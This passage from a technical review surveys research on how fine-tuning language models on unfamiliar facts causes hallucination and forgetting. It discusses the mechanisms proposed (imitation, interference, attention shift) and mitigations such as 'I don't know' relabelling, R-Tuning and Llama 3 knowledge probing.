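The 2024 experiment could not have shown this because it used the same share of unknown facts for every type of question. Together, the two studies suggest that developers should worry less about the overall share of unknown facts than about subjects where nearly everything is new to the model, such as a company's internal products.

### How much ordinary fine-tuning fails to teach

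The regression counts only unknown facts that the model has learned, so it matters how many of them a model learns in a normal training run. Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Supervised Fine-Tuning Fails to Learn*, looked for training examples that models still get wrong after the loss has stopped falling. They turned each example into a multiple-choice question with the original response as the correct option. They asked the tuned model each question five times and counted the example as unlearned if all five answers were wrong.

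On average, 15.3% of the examples in ten datasets were unlearned. The share of facts that the models could not state unprompted is probably higher, because recognizing an answer is easier than producing it. The rule is also strict, since an example counts as unlearned only if the model is wrong in all five attempts. A model that guessed at random among four options, independently each time, would be right at least once about 76% of the time, so an unlearned example is usually one where the model keeps choosing a wrong option.

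Xue and colleagues give five reasons for these failures:

- The base model lacks the knowledge that the example depends on.
- The example contradicts something the model believes strongly.
- Examples in the dataset contradict each other.
- Later examples displace earlier ones.
- The training is too short for rare or complicated patterns.

To test the first reason, they collected about 20 documents on each unknown entity, continued the model's pretraining on a mixture of these and general text, and then repeated the fine-tuning. Accuracy on medical, legal and financial tests rose by 9.4% to 14.1%. Fine-tuning for more epochs helped only slightly. The extra documents may also have covered some of the material in the tests, so the gain may not come entirely from examples that the model had previously failed to learn.

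Both this study and the 2024 one found that fine-tuning is a slow way to teach facts. PaLM eventually learned its whole training set, but this took up to 50 epochs on about 6,000 very short answers. The 2024 results imply that a developer whose model never learns the unknown examples gains nothing from them but avoids most of the harm. But Dang and colleagues found damage after three epochs, and they used 20 when they wanted a model to learn most of the unknown facts. This suggests that some of the harm comes well before the learning is complete.

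### What a model does when it doesn't know

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, tested the part of the imitation argument that concerns invention. Their idea is that a model can't easily fit the right answer to an unfamiliar training question, but it can still lower its loss by learning what answers to unfamiliar questions tend to look like. If it had to give the same response probabilities $P$ for all of them, the best choice would be

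$$P_{\text{unf}} = \arg\min_{P} \sum_{i \in \text{unfamiliar}} -\log P(y_i)$$

where $y_i$ is the target response to question $i$. The solution is simply how often each response occurs among the unfamiliar examples. Kang and colleagues call it an intelligent "blind guess", and predicted that a tuned model would fall back on it whenever a new question was unfamiliar.

One experiment tested this with Llama 2 7B on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. In one training set, the correct options were spread evenly over A, B, C and D. In another, the correct options for familiar questions were still spread evenly, but those for unfamiliar questions were split evenly between B and C. On those unfamiliar questions, guessing evenly among all four letters gives a loss of 1.386, while guessing evenly between B and C gives 0.693, so a model can lower its loss by learning the pattern.

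Both models gave the correct letter the highest probability on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the first model's predictions moved towards equal probabilities for all four letters, and the second's moved towards an even split between B and C. The correct letters in the test had no such pattern, so the second model must have learned it from the unfamiliar training examples.

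The team then trained three models on TriviaQA, a closed-book quiz. They judged how familiar each question was to the base model by sampling 12 answers from it and counting the wrong ones.

| Training answers | Responses to unfamiliar test questions |
|---|---|
| The correct answer to every question | Mostly wrong answers |
| "I don't know" for unfamiliar questions, correct answers for the rest | Increasingly "I don't know" |
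| The same number of "I don't know" answers, placed at random | A mixture that does not depend on familiarity |

The third model is a control. Its training data contained "I don't know" as often as the second model's, but it did not learn when to give that answer. The result depended on which questions were paired with it, so the base model must already carry some signal of whether a question is familiar, and fine-tuning can attach a response to that signal. When the training answers to unfamiliar questions are confident and specific, the model learns to answer other unfamiliar questions the same way.

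Schulman and Goldberg worried about this habit, and here it does spread to new questions. Reinforcement learning produced the same effect through the reward. In one multiple-choice experiment, a correct answer scored 2 points and an error scored −3, so a random guess among four options scored −1.75 on average. The model learned to guess on unfamiliar questions when abstaining also scored −3, and to abstain when abstaining scored 0.

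Longer answers show the same pattern. The team fine-tuned Llama 2 on plot summaries and found that its summaries contained fewer true statements and more false ones as the subjects became less familiar. When asked about *Sam and Friends*, an early television puppet show by Jim Henson, the model described a small, yellow, furry dog who lives with a boy called Jimmy. This summary was about as detailed as the one it gave for a film of *The Hobbit*.

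Kang and colleagues trained each model for a single kind of task, and their account covers wholly unfamiliar questions better than the many that are partly familiar to a model. They changed the answers attached to unfamiliar questions, whereas the 2024 experiment replaced unknown facts with known ones. Their results therefore show that those answers determine the form of a model's hallucinations, but not how much less a model would hallucinate without training on such questions.

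### A small model trained on a larger model's answers

If the imitation argument is right, a small model should guess more after training on answers from a model that knows more. Wee and Baghdadi (2024), in *Exploring the Knowledge Mismatch Hypothesis*, tested this with the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA. Each base model answered a set of TriviaQA questions, and the researchers made its answers into a training set, replacing the wrong ones with "I don't know". They trained the 7B model on either its own training set or the 13B model's, and tested it on 17,524 new questions.

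| Epochs | Own set: wrong | Own set: correct | Own set: "I don't know" | 13B set: wrong | 13B set: correct | 13B set: "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 675 | 7,205 | 9,644 | 1,168 | 8,390 | 7,966 |
| 2 | 1,072 | 7,019 | 9,433 | 1,546 | 7,904 | 8,074 |
| 3 | 704 | 7,362 | 9,458 | 1,459 | 7,495 | 8,570 |
| 4 | 643 | 7,016 | 9,865 | 2,150 | 7,887 | 7,487 |
| 5 | 426 | 6,614 | 10,484 | 1,134 | 7,475 | 8,915 |

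Training the small model on the 13B model's answers led to more than twice as many errors on average as training it on its own answers. Wee and Baghdadi take this as confirmation of the hypothesis, but they also note that the 13B model got more questions right, so its set contained fewer "I don't know" answers, and that alone could make the small model more likely to answer. The small model trained on the 13B model's set also gave more correct answers after every epoch. After one epoch, it attempted 1,678 more questions than the small model trained on its own set and gave 1,185 more correct answers.

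That looks more like a lower threshold for answering than a habit of making things up. The later epochs fit the hypothesis better. After three epochs, the 13B set produced 755 more errors and only 133 more correct answers. But the error counts vary considerably between epochs, and the study covers one pair of models. A third training set would have separated the two explanations, much as random placement did for Kang and colleagues. It would have used the 13B model's answers but included as many "I don't know" responses as the small model's own set.

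### Unknown claims in ordinary assistant answers

Instruction data mostly consists of longer responses that mix known and unknown facts with advice, opinions and explanation. Becker and colleagues varied the share of known claims in such responses, using the same OpenAssistant data and Qwen base model as in their comparison with Tülu 3.

They had a language model split every response into separate claims and write five questions about each factual claim. The base model answered each question twice. A claim counted as known if answers to at least two questions supported it and answers to at most two contradicted it. For example, one response included the correct claim that dark matter is thought to make up about 85% of the matter in the universe. All ten of Qwen's answers gave 27%, which is roughly dark matter's share of all matter and energy combined, so this true claim counted as unknown.

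The team made three versions of the data, in which 100%, 50% or none of the factual claims were known. Each version had the same prompts, with 1,777 ordinary responses and 302 refusals. The team tested the tuned models on the same 500 varied subjects and 500 biographies as before, and counted the claims supported by evidence in the same way.

| Known share in training | Claims per training response | Varied subjects: refusals | Varied subjects: supported claims | Biographies: refusals | Biographies: supported claims |
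|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 16.5 | 97 | 84.7% | 214 | 51.8% |
| 50% | 13.8 | 45 | 78.7% | 13 | 39.5% |
| 0% | 12.6 | 22 | 79.0% | 4 | 39.1% |

Training on known claims alone gave the most accurate models, as expected from the imitation argument. Reducing the share of known claims from 100% to 50% lowered accuracy by 6 points on the varied subjects and 12 on the biographies, but removing the rest made no further difference.

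The refusals may explain much of this. All three models were trained on 302 refusals, yet the one trained on known claims declined to write 214 of the 500 biographies, while the one trained on unknown claims declined only 4. The blind-guess account predicts this difference. When the ordinary responses contain only known claims, almost all the training examples with questions the model can't answer are refusals, but when those responses are full of unknown claims, most such questions are paired with confident answers.

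Refusing also raises the percentage of supported claims among the remaining answers, because a model that declines the obscure subjects answers only the easier ones. Answer length also matters. The published totals for the varied subjects imply about 2.4, 3.5 and 2.5 unsupported claims per answer for the models whose training data was 100%, 50% and 0% known. The model trained on unknown claims therefore made hardly more errors per answer than the one trained on known claims, but its answers were shorter. Its training responses had also been shorter, which the researchers name as the one factor they did not control.

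A model trained on the original OpenAssistant responses had 76.6% of its claims about the varied subjects supported. This is lower than for the model trained on no known claims, even though about 79% of the factual claims in the original responses were known to Qwen by the same test. The two models are not directly comparable, because the original data had more examples and lacked the 302 added refusals. Still, the share of known claims isn't the only thing that affects a model's accuracy. Scoring the three models only on subjects that all of them described would show how much of the remaining difference comes from more accurate facts and how much from declining at the right times.

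## What happens inside the model when it learns facts it did not know?

A model that learns where obscure places are can then give wrong answers about places it knew well, and even about who founded a company. The experiments on tuning data show that this happens, but not why. Kaplan and colleagues compare three explanations, which could all be partly true but make different predictions.

One explanation is that the model learns a habit, as in the imitation argument. SFT rewards an answer to every training question, so the model learns to answer without relying on what it has stored. If so, the harm should depend on how many unknown facts the model trains on, not on the names of the people or places in them.

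Another possible explanation is limited storage. If a network has room for only so many facts, new ones will displace old ones. The damage should then spread over everything the model knows and grow with the number of new facts.

The third explanation is interference. A model represents similar things in similar ways, so a weight update that stores a fact about one town will also alter the model's answers about similar towns. Facts about things unlike anything the model knows should therefore do little harm, however many it learns.

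### Known, unknown and held-out facts

Kaplan and colleagues divided real facts into three groups to measure forgetting separately from learning. The facts covered which country a place is in, a country's capital, and a creative work's language and country of origin. Before any tuning, the team asked a Qwen 2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters about each fact, using 20 different prompts.

| Facts | Base model's answers | Used in training? | What later accuracy shows |
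|---|---|---|---|
| Known (8,000) | Always right | Yes | Whether the model has learned the question format |
| Unknown (8,000) | Never right | Yes | How many new facts it has learned |
| Held-out | Always right | No | How many old facts it can still produce |

Within two epochs, the model answered nearly all the known questions and 93% of the held-out questions correctly. It learned the unknown facts more slowly. As its accuracy on them rose to about 95%, its accuracy on the held-out questions fell to 78%, and it stopped falling once the model had learned the unknown facts. When the training data left out the unknown facts, held-out accuracy stayed at about 96%. Two larger models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, ended 11 to 12 points below versions trained only on known facts.

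Accuracy fell more on MaybeKnown facts, which the base model had got right with only some of the prompts. In the small model, it dropped from about 64% to 43%.

WeaklyKnown facts, which the base model had produced only in random samples, were an exception. Training on well-known facts alone cut accuracy on WeaklyKnown facts from about 15% to below 5%, while adding unknown facts left it near 14%. Gekhman and colleagues had found something similar in PaLM. After 50 epochs, the model trained on unknown facts answered 12.2% of questions about WeaklyKnown facts correctly, compared with 8.5% for the one trained on the best-known facts. So training only on the best-known facts protects other well-known facts but may make WeaklyKnown ones harder to retrieve.

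### A million invented places

Tests on the real facts can't distinguish between the three explanations, because every new fact is about something with an ordinary name. Kaplan and colleagues therefore invented places and randomly assigned each one to a real country. In one version, they made the names from pieces of real place names, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena. In the other, they named each place with a random identifier such as Loc_fcfb46ee. The question was always which country the place was in.

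The model learned every invented fact in both versions. With a million name-like places, its accuracy on held-out facts fell 39 points from its peak. With random identifiers, accuracy fell 0 to 4 points at every scale from a thousand places to a million.

This is hard to reconcile with limited storage, because a million random identifiers need as much space as a million names. The amount of information is also small. Picking one of about 200 countries takes $\log_2 200$, or 7.6 bits, so a million such choices take less than one megabyte, while the model's weights take up about three gigabytes at 16 bits each.

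It is also evidence against a habit that ignores names, because both versions train the model to answer the same question in the same way. But a habit could depend on the type of name. Every random identifier starts with "Loc_", which sets these questions apart, and experiments by Kang and colleagues showed that a model can learn to give one kind of response to one recognizable class of question. A model might learn to guess whenever it sees "Loc_" and still answer questions about Milan normally.

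Kaplan and colleagues next created intermediate kinds of names by replacing one or two pieces of each name-like string with pieces from the random identifiers. They then trained the model on 10,000 facts about each kind of name. They had already used cosine similarity to measure how closely the base model's internal representation of each kind of name resembled its representations of real cities.

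| Invented names | Mean cosine with real cities | Fall on held-out facts (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 |
| Two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 |
| One piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 |
| Name-like | 0.71 | 10.3 |

The order is the same in both columns. A probe trained to tell cities from other things also ranked the four kinds this way. The similarities come from pretraining rather than tuning.

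Changing the kind of answer, by contrast, made little difference. The team repeated the million-fact test with invented country names or random labels in place of the real countries. The model lost between 38 and 41 points with every kind of answer when the places had name-like names, and 4 points when they had random identifiers.

The team also measured how far the representations of the held-out places moved in a middle layer of the network, using one minus the cosine between the old and new representations. They moved by about 5% in the first epoch regardless of the training data, probably because the model was learning the question format. After that, the movement stayed near 5% with random identifiers but grew to about 11% with name-like places. Self-distillation, which penalises departures from an earlier copy's output probabilities, kept the movement near 5% even with name-like places.

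### A memory in which similar names overlap

To explain why resemblance should matter, Kaplan and colleagues treat the model's store of facts as an associative memory, which retrieves an answer when given a cue. The cue is the model's internal representation of the subject, a list of numbers called the subject's key. Each possible answer is also represented by a list of numbers, called its answer vector.

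Write $k_x$ for the key of subject $x$, $u_y$ for the vector of answer $y$, and $f(x)$ for the answer stored for $x$. The whole memory is one matrix, and a multiplication gives the score of any answer for any subject:

$$W = \sum_x u_{f(x)}\, k_x^\top, \qquad s_y(x) = u_y^\top W k_x$$

The model gives the answer with the highest score. If all the keys were at right angles to each other, each subject would retrieve only its own fact. Real keys overlap, so asking about Milan also retrieves a little of what the memory holds about similar cities.

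A training step on a new subject $j$ with answer $a_j$ adds another term to the matrix. The score of answer $y$ for an old subject $h$ then changes by

$$\delta_y(h) = \eta\,\langle u_y,\; u_{a_j} - \bar u_j\rangle\,\langle k_j, k_h\rangle$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, and the angle brackets mean multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. $\bar u_j$ is the average of the answer vectors, weighted by the probabilities the model currently gives them for the new subject. The last factor is the overlap between the two keys, and if it is zero, the old fact doesn't change.

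An invented example has only two countries, Italy with the vector (1, 0) and Greece with the vector (0, 1). The memory holds one fact, that Milan is in Italy, and Milan's key is (1, 0). For Milan, Italy scores 1 and Greece scores 0.

Bergadena has the key (0.8, 0.6), which overlaps with Milan's by 0.8. Before any training on Bergadena, its scores are therefore 0.8 for Italy and 0 for Greece. Converting these scores to probabilities gives $\bar u_j$ = (0.69, 0.31). Training on "Bergadena is in Greece" with a learning rate of 1 changes Bergadena's scores by (0, 1) − (0.69, 0.31) = (−0.69, 0.69). Milan's scores change by 0.8 times this amount, so its score for Italy drops by 0.55 and its score for Greece rises by 0.55.

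The table compares this with a random identifier whose key is (0.1, 0.995).

| Training step | Overlap with Milan | Italy's score for Milan | Greece's score for Milan |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| "Loc_fcfb46ee is in Greece" | 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| "Bergadena is in Greece" | 0.8 | 0.45 | 0.55 |

After one training step on the Bergadena fact, the model places Milan in Greece. The step on the random identifier teaches its fact just as well but barely changes the model's predictions about Milan.

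A real model learns thousands of facts with many different answers, so the pushes partly cancel. What remains is a random disturbance that grows with the number of new facts and the square of their overlaps. Kaplan and colleagues estimate the chance of forgetting subject $h$ as

$$\Pr[\text{forget } h] \approx g\!\left(\frac{m_h}{\eta\sqrt{S_h/d}}\right), \qquad S_h = \sum_j \langle k_j, k_h\rangle^2$$

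where $m_h$ is the lead that the correct answer had over its nearest rival before tuning, $d$ is the number of entries in a key, and $g$ is some decreasing function. Forgetting should therefore rise with the number of new facts and with their similarity to the old one. It should also be worse for facts with a narrow lead, which fits the heavier losses among facts the model only partly knew.

The model predicts an ordering, not exact amounts, and Kaplan and colleagues present it that way. Their derivation assumes that every new fact has a different answer and that no held-out fact shares any of these answers. Countries repeat constantly in their data, so neither assumption holds. The derivation also keeps the keys fixed during training, although their own measurements show that the keys change.

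The measured similarities can't go directly into the equation either. A million random identifiers with a mean cosine of 0.45 would give an $S_h$ of at least 200,000, while 10,000 name-like places would give at most 10,000, even if every cosine were 1. The equation would then predict more forgetting from the identifiers, but they caused a loss of at most 4 points and the names caused a loss of 10.3. The cosines seem to rank the four kinds of name correctly but not to measure the overlaps that cause the forgetting. Perhaps much of the similarity comes from features that all inputs share, and training on the known facts corrects for those.

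### Losing sight of the name

A model can also keep a fact in its weights but stop using the part of the prompt that retrieves it. Language models combine information from different tokens through attention, which sets how much each earlier token contributes to the next prediction. In "What sport does Patrick Edema play?", the name identifies the fact, while the other words indicate only that the answer is a sport.

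Ghosal, Hashimoto and Raghunathan (2024) show in *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction* how tuning could weaken the name's contribution. They analyse a network with a single attention layer and define a fact's salience as how strongly the name alone points to the correct answer. Each training step raises the weight of whichever part of the question does more to produce the right answer. For a fact with low salience, that part is often the wording, because "soccer" is a good guess for any question about sport. Since all questions about sport share this wording, the change lowers the weight of every name in them.

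Suppose a minor cricketer's name contributes 3 points to "cricket" and the wording contributes 2 points to "soccer", each multiplied by its attention weight. With equal weights of 0.5, cricket scores 1.5 and soccer scores 1. If tuning lowers the name's weight to 0.3 and raises the wording's to 0.7, soccer leads by 1.4 to 0.9. A famous cricketer's name that contributes 8 points would still put cricket ahead, by 2.4 to 1.4. Well-stored facts can therefore survive a shift that hides weaker ones, even though the weaker ones remain in the model's parameters.

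Ghosal and colleagues tested this on Llama 7B with two sets of training questions, one about popular subjects, such as which country Chrysler is in, and the other about obscure ones. Both sets had the same answers (USA, soccer and actor). The test questions all had other answers, so a model that had only learned to output "soccer" would fail.

| Tuning data | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 20.1% |
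| Obscure subjects | 37.4% |
| Popular subjects | 44.5% |

Attention to the names was also lower in the model tuned on obscure subjects. As the theory predicts, the two tuned models did about equally well on the most popular fifth of the test subjects, but the model tuned on famous subjects did better on the less popular ones.

Both tuned models were more accurate than the untuned one, so tuning on obscure facts helped, but less than tuning on better-known facts. Some of the obscure facts were probably also unknown to Llama. But Ghosal and colleagues found the same gap in a small simulated model that had seen every fact in pretraining and could recall all of them in their original format. A weakly stored fact can therefore cause this effect even if it is not new to the model. More pretraining narrowed the gap.

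Even a few well-known facts in the training data seem to help a lot. In further tests on real questions, training on a random half of the data worked nearly as well as training on the most popular half, and much better than training on the least popular half. In the theory, well-stored facts raise the weight of every name and poorly stored ones lower it.

### Bringing the name back

Dang and colleagues looked for the same effect in their experiments on invented people. They measured how much attention the model gave to the person's name just before it produced the answer. Attention to the name fell along with accuracy as the share of unknown facts rose, and it fell faster when they removed the remaining known facts of the same type.

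To test whether the drop in attention to names caused the drop in accuracy, the team added a penalty for changing the outputs of the attention layers. This reduced the damage both to the affected type of question and to real-world questions. However, the penalty also made a model trained only on known facts about 4% less accurate, because learning those facts normally increases attention to names. The penalty may also have limited other changes, so this is good but not conclusive evidence that the drop in attention causes the loss of accuracy.

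In a second experiment, Dang and colleagues trained a model first on unknown facts alone, then on known facts, which made up 20% of all the training data. Accuracy came close to that of a model trained only on known facts, and attention to names recovered. Training on the same examples in shuffled order worked less well.

The late batch was about people who weren't in the test, and the model couldn't infer one person's university from another's. Accuracy recovered even on question types missing from that batch. Most of the lost facts must therefore still have been in the weights, and the late training made them accessible again.

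The damage also occurs in larger models. After one epoch on unknown facts of one type, Qwen models with 8 and 32 billion parameters lost 81% and 74% of their accuracy on that type. They lost less than 3% on the other types, for which the training data still contained known facts.

Dang and colleagues also tested how the damage spreads from one question to another. They trained the model with unknown facts on tasks such as answering "Who died first?" about two people, then tested it on variants. One was "Who died later?", which has nearly the same words but the opposite meaning. Another was a question about which of the two had died at an earlier date, worded very differently from the original.

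| Wording compared with training | Meaning | Shared tokens | Fall in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | 100% | 25.6% |
| Similar | Same | 97% | 18.8% |
| Similar | Different | 89% | 16.6% |
| Different | Same | 62% | 6.7% |
| Different | Different | 52% | 5.9% |

The damage followed the wording of the questions much more closely than their meaning. This fits the account of Ghosal and colleagues, in which the shift in attention is tied to the question's wording. The finding is also a problem for a memory model based only on names. Training on unknown birth years had hardly affected answers about death years, although the names in both kinds of question came from the same pool. Known death years in the training data would have protected those answers, but a fuller memory model would still need keys that depend on the question as well as the name.

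### Confidence about people who were not in the training data

*How do language models learn facts?* (Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) reports that confident errors appear well before instruction tuning. The researchers pretrained a small model, with 44 million parameters, on biographies of invented people, each with a birthplace, a university, an employer and three other attributes.

The model first learned how common each answer was overall, such as how many people had attended each university. Its loss then stopped improving for a long time, until it began to learn facts about individuals. From that point, it also became overconfident about people who were not in the training data.

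A model that has learned nothing about a person should spread its probability according to how common each answer is. If 50 universities were equally common, each would get a probability of 0.02, for a loss of $\ln 50$, or 3.9. A model that puts 0.9 on one wrong university and divides the rest equally among the other 49 has a loss of 6.2. Zucchet and colleagues saw the loss increase in this way for unseen people, though the model was still less confident about them than about people it had learned about.

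The model's guesses here were too confident, which goes beyond Gao's version of the imitation argument, where the guesses match the real chances. Overlapping keys may explain this. In the worked example, the name Bergadena resembled Milan, so the memory gave Italy a probability of 0.69 before it had learned anything about Bergadena. A new person's name could retrieve a mixture of other people's facts in the same way.

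Zucchet and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on new people. Its knowledge of the original people collapsed within a few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones, and more new people made the collapse worse. Fine-tuning on some of the original people caused no such damage. Adding biographies of the original people to the new data, a technique called replay, helped the model recover some of what it had lost but did not prevent the early collapse.

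The team first suspected attention, but the attention patterns barely changed. They then reproduced the main results in a tiny network without attention, built like a language model's feed-forward layers. Those layers process each token position separately, and earlier research suggests that they store many of a model's facts. The damage therefore seemed to come from newly stored facts corrupting old ones. Kaplan and colleagues later argued the same. When they froze the attention layers and trained only the feed-forward ones, their model forgot as much as in ordinary tuning.

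This conflicts with what Dang and colleagues found, but a difference between the experiments might explain it. Zucchet and colleagues used the same kinds of sentence in pretraining and fine-tuning, so their model had no new format to learn. In the other two attention studies, the facts appeared in biographies or other text, and the model then had to answer questions about them. The theory of Ghosal and colleagues depends on this change of format, because the wording of the question is new and the model has not yet learned how much weight to give it. Freezing the attention layers doesn't resolve the conflict, because changes elsewhere in the network can still alter where attention goes.

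### Interference, habit or both?

Interference best explains why models lose well-known facts about similar things. It accounts for the large difference between name-like places and random identifiers, the graded result, and the movement of the held-out representations, none of which limited storage explains. But the recovery in Dang and colleagues' experiment shows that some of the forgetting is a failure to access facts the model still stores. A memory model in which new entries overwrite old ones doesn't obviously predict this.

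Harm to unrelated questions, such as PaLM's errors about company founders, is harder to interpret. In Dang and colleagues' study, learning one type of unknown fact about invented people lowered accuracy on real-world questions from 19.9% to between 14.3% and 17.9%. A general habit of answering without looking anything up would explain this directly. Interference could also explain it if the model's representations of unrelated questions still overlap a little, but neither study measured that overlap. In both studies, accuracy fell less on unrelated questions than on the question types trained with unknown facts. But in Dang and colleagues' study, it fell more on real-world questions than on the other question types about invented people, for which the training data still contained known facts.

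The habit explanation has a stronger case when the model has never learned the fact. The associative memory always returns its highest-scoring answer, so it can explain why a model says Italy rather than Greece, but not why it answers at all instead of saying "I don't know". Kang and colleagues changed whether models answered by changing the training answers to unfamiliar questions. Gekhman and colleagues found that the same change also stopped the late fall in accuracy. With "I don't know" as the target for every unknown fact, accuracy on the questions PaLM still answered was 61.8% both at early stopping and after 50 epochs. Both explanations fit this result, because the new targets removed both the reward for guessing and the new facts.

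An easy way to test whether interference or learned guessing causes the errors would be to look at which wrong countries a model gives for places it used to know. Kaplan and colleagues assigned countries to their invented places at random. If interference is the cause, the model should tend to place Milan in the country assigned to the invented names most like Milan. If the model has learned to guess, its errors should follow the overall mix of countries in the training data, whatever the names look like.

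Separating the two properly would take an experiment that varies the names and lets the model abstain. Researchers could start with a model that answers questions about known places and responds "I don't know" to questions about unfamiliar ones. They would train one copy on places with ordinary-looking names and another on places labeled with random identifiers. Both copies would be trained on the same countries as answers, and the identifiers would have no shared prefix that makes them easy to recognize. Researchers would train a third copy on the ordinary-looking names with "I don't know" as every answer, then give all three copies the same tests.

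| Test | If interference is responsible | If a general habit is responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Known places | Many more errors after name-like places than after identifiers | Similar errors after both |
| New name-like places | More guesses mainly after name-like places | More guesses after both |
| Founders of unfamiliar companies | Little change | More guesses after both |

The third copy would show whether seeing the names is harmful in itself. If that copy kept its accuracy on known places and still abstained on unfamiliar ones, the damage would have to come from learning specific answers.

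Kaplan and colleagues varied the names but did not let the model abstain, while Kang and colleagues varied the answers but not the names. In the combined experiment, name-like places could well cause most of the forgetting, while both sets of confident answers could make the model guess more often about companies it has never learned about.

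## Can the training answers be fitted to what the model already knows?

Interference and learned guessing both begin with training answers the model doesn't know, so a developer can try to reduce both by changing those answers before training. The simplest change is to keep every question and replace the unknown answers with "I don't know". For longer responses, a developer can remove the claims the model doesn't know or have the model write the response itself.

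### Replacing unknown answers with "I don't know"

Gekhman and colleagues tried this on a training set in which half the facts were unknown to PaLM. At early stopping, the relabelled model was right on 61.8% of the questions it answered, compared with 43.0% for a model trained on the original answers. But it answered only 58.7% of the test questions, and the other model answered all of them. For every 100 questions, that gives these results:

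| Training answers | Correct | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 43.0 | 57.0 | 0 |
| Relabelled | 36.3 | 22.4 | 41.3 |

The relabelled model gave fewer correct answers in total. Its accuracy rose because most of the questions it declined were ones it would have got wrong, and a model can do that without recalling any more facts. It gave 6.7 fewer correct answers and 34.6 fewer wrong ones, so relabelling is still worthwhile if a wrong answer does more than about a fifth as much harm as a correct answer does good.

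*R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2023) had already proposed such a method. The base model answers each training question once, and the question counts as certain if the answer is right and uncertain if it is wrong. The main version keeps the correct answer in both cases and adds a prompt asking whether the model answered accurately from its internal knowledge, with "I am sure" or "I am unsure" as the target. A variant replaces the answer to uncertain questions. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) calls R-Tuning broadly adopted and describes it in this second form. The two forms should have different effects, because a model trained on "Hexham. I am unsure" still learns from the unknown fact and remains exposed to interference.

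One answer is a crude test of knowledge. Zhang and colleagues also tried sampling ten answers and calculating their entropy, which measures how much they disagree:

$$u = -\sum_j p_j \ln p_j$$

Here $p_j$ is the share of the ten answers that give answer $j$. If all ten name Hexham as the surveyor's birthplace, $u$ is 0. If five name Hexham, three Ludlow and two Wisbech, $u$ is 1.03. The half of the questions with the highest entropy have "I am unsure" added to their answers. This version can sort the questions without an answer key, and it generally separated right answers from wrong ones better than the single-answer version did. However, it misses consistent errors. If the model names Ludlow all ten times, $u$ is also 0, so the model would train on "Hexham. I am sure".

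The team tested the method by ranking each model's answers by confidence and calculating average precision, which is high when correct answers rank above wrong ones. With three correct answers and one wrong one, for example, the score is 100% if the wrong answer comes last and 64% if it comes first. On exam subjects like those in training, R-Tuning raised the score of a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model from 51.9% to 68.9%. Results on unfamiliar subjects were mixed, and in one test of the 7-billion-parameter model the score fell from 78.1% to 74.6%.

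The team also tested the models on questions with no true answer, such as ones about invented concepts. R-Tuned models refused 87% to 99% of them, while ordinarily tuned models refused 1% to 35%. But these test sets contained only unanswerable questions, so a model that always said it was unsure would have scored 100%.

### When a model refuses too much

*Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* (2024) reports that relabelling made models refuse many questions they could have answered, and gives two causes. First, questions that the model represents similarly can have opposite labels. If the model knows one minor surveyor's birthplace but not another's, it is trained to answer the question about the first and to refuse a similar question about the second. Second, the model's knowledge changes during training while the labels stay the same.

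In *Gradual Learning*, Li, Fu and colleagues (2024) measured how much training changes what a model knows. They trained two models only on MaybeKnown facts, which a model gets right with some prompts but not others, and then sorted the whole dataset again by how well each model knew the facts.

| Change in category | Qwen2 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown facts that became MaybeKnown or better | 3% | 8% |
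| WeaklyKnown facts that became MaybeKnown or better | 31% | 43% |
| HighlyKnown facts that dropped to a lower category | 21% | 14% |

Some facts change category whenever the test is repeated, because the prompts and samples are random, but Li and colleagues attribute a significant part of the change to training. The WeaklyKnown row matters most for relabelling. A base model usually gets these facts wrong in a single attempt, so R-Tuning would label most of them as uncertain, and many of those labels would be out of date by the end of training. To address this, Li and colleagues sort the facts again after a first round of training and add those that have become MaybeKnown to a second round.

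A model can also learn to refuse in response to the wrong cue. In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), half the training prompts included an instruction to say "I don't know" to unanswerable questions. When the test prompts omitted this instruction, accuracy on unanswerable questions fell to zero. The model had apparently learned to follow the instruction rather than to recognize such questions.

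The order in which a model learns different kinds of refusal also matters. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) compares models that learned to refuse both harmful requests and questions beyond their knowledge. Teaching the safety refusals first substantially reduced general ability and the number of correct answers, while teaching them second preserved both.

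*Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* (2025) uses two passes to test whether a model refuses questions it could answer, which a simple count of refusals can't show. The model may refuse questions in the first pass, but must answer those same questions in the second. If it gets many of them right, it was refusing too much.

### Knowledge probing in Llama 3

Meta used a form of relabelling to train Llama 3. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the developers followed the principle that post-training should teach a model to "know what it knows" instead of adding knowledge. They generated training examples in six steps, illustrated here with the invented example of the surveyor.

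1. Take a passage from the pretraining data, such as a short biography that gives Hexham as the surveyor's birthplace.
2. Have Llama 3 write a factual question about the passage: where was the surveyor born?
3. Sample several answers from Llama 3, say Ludlow, Wisbech and Ludlow again.
4. Have Llama 3 judge the answers against the passage. All three are wrong.
5. Have Llama 3 judge how informative they are. All three name a specific town.
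6. If the answers are consistently informative and wrong, have Llama 3 write a refusal to use as the training response.

Step 5 limits refusals to cases where the model would otherwise mislead someone. If Llama 3 had answered "somewhere in England", there would be less need to teach it to refuse.

The procedure needs no outside teacher, and the passage gives the judge a reference for the correct answer. It also tests facts that the model has read, so it finds the ones the model saw in pretraining but fails to recall. Some of these facts may still be stored in the weights, and training the model to refuse then teaches it to withhold answers it could have given with reasoning or a different prompt. Pretraining text also contains mistakes and contradictions, so Meta collected a limited set of labelled examples on sensitive topics where these are common.

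Meta gives no separate figure for how much the probing reduced hallucination. The Dolci filters described earlier include no comparable check.

### Letting the model write its own answers

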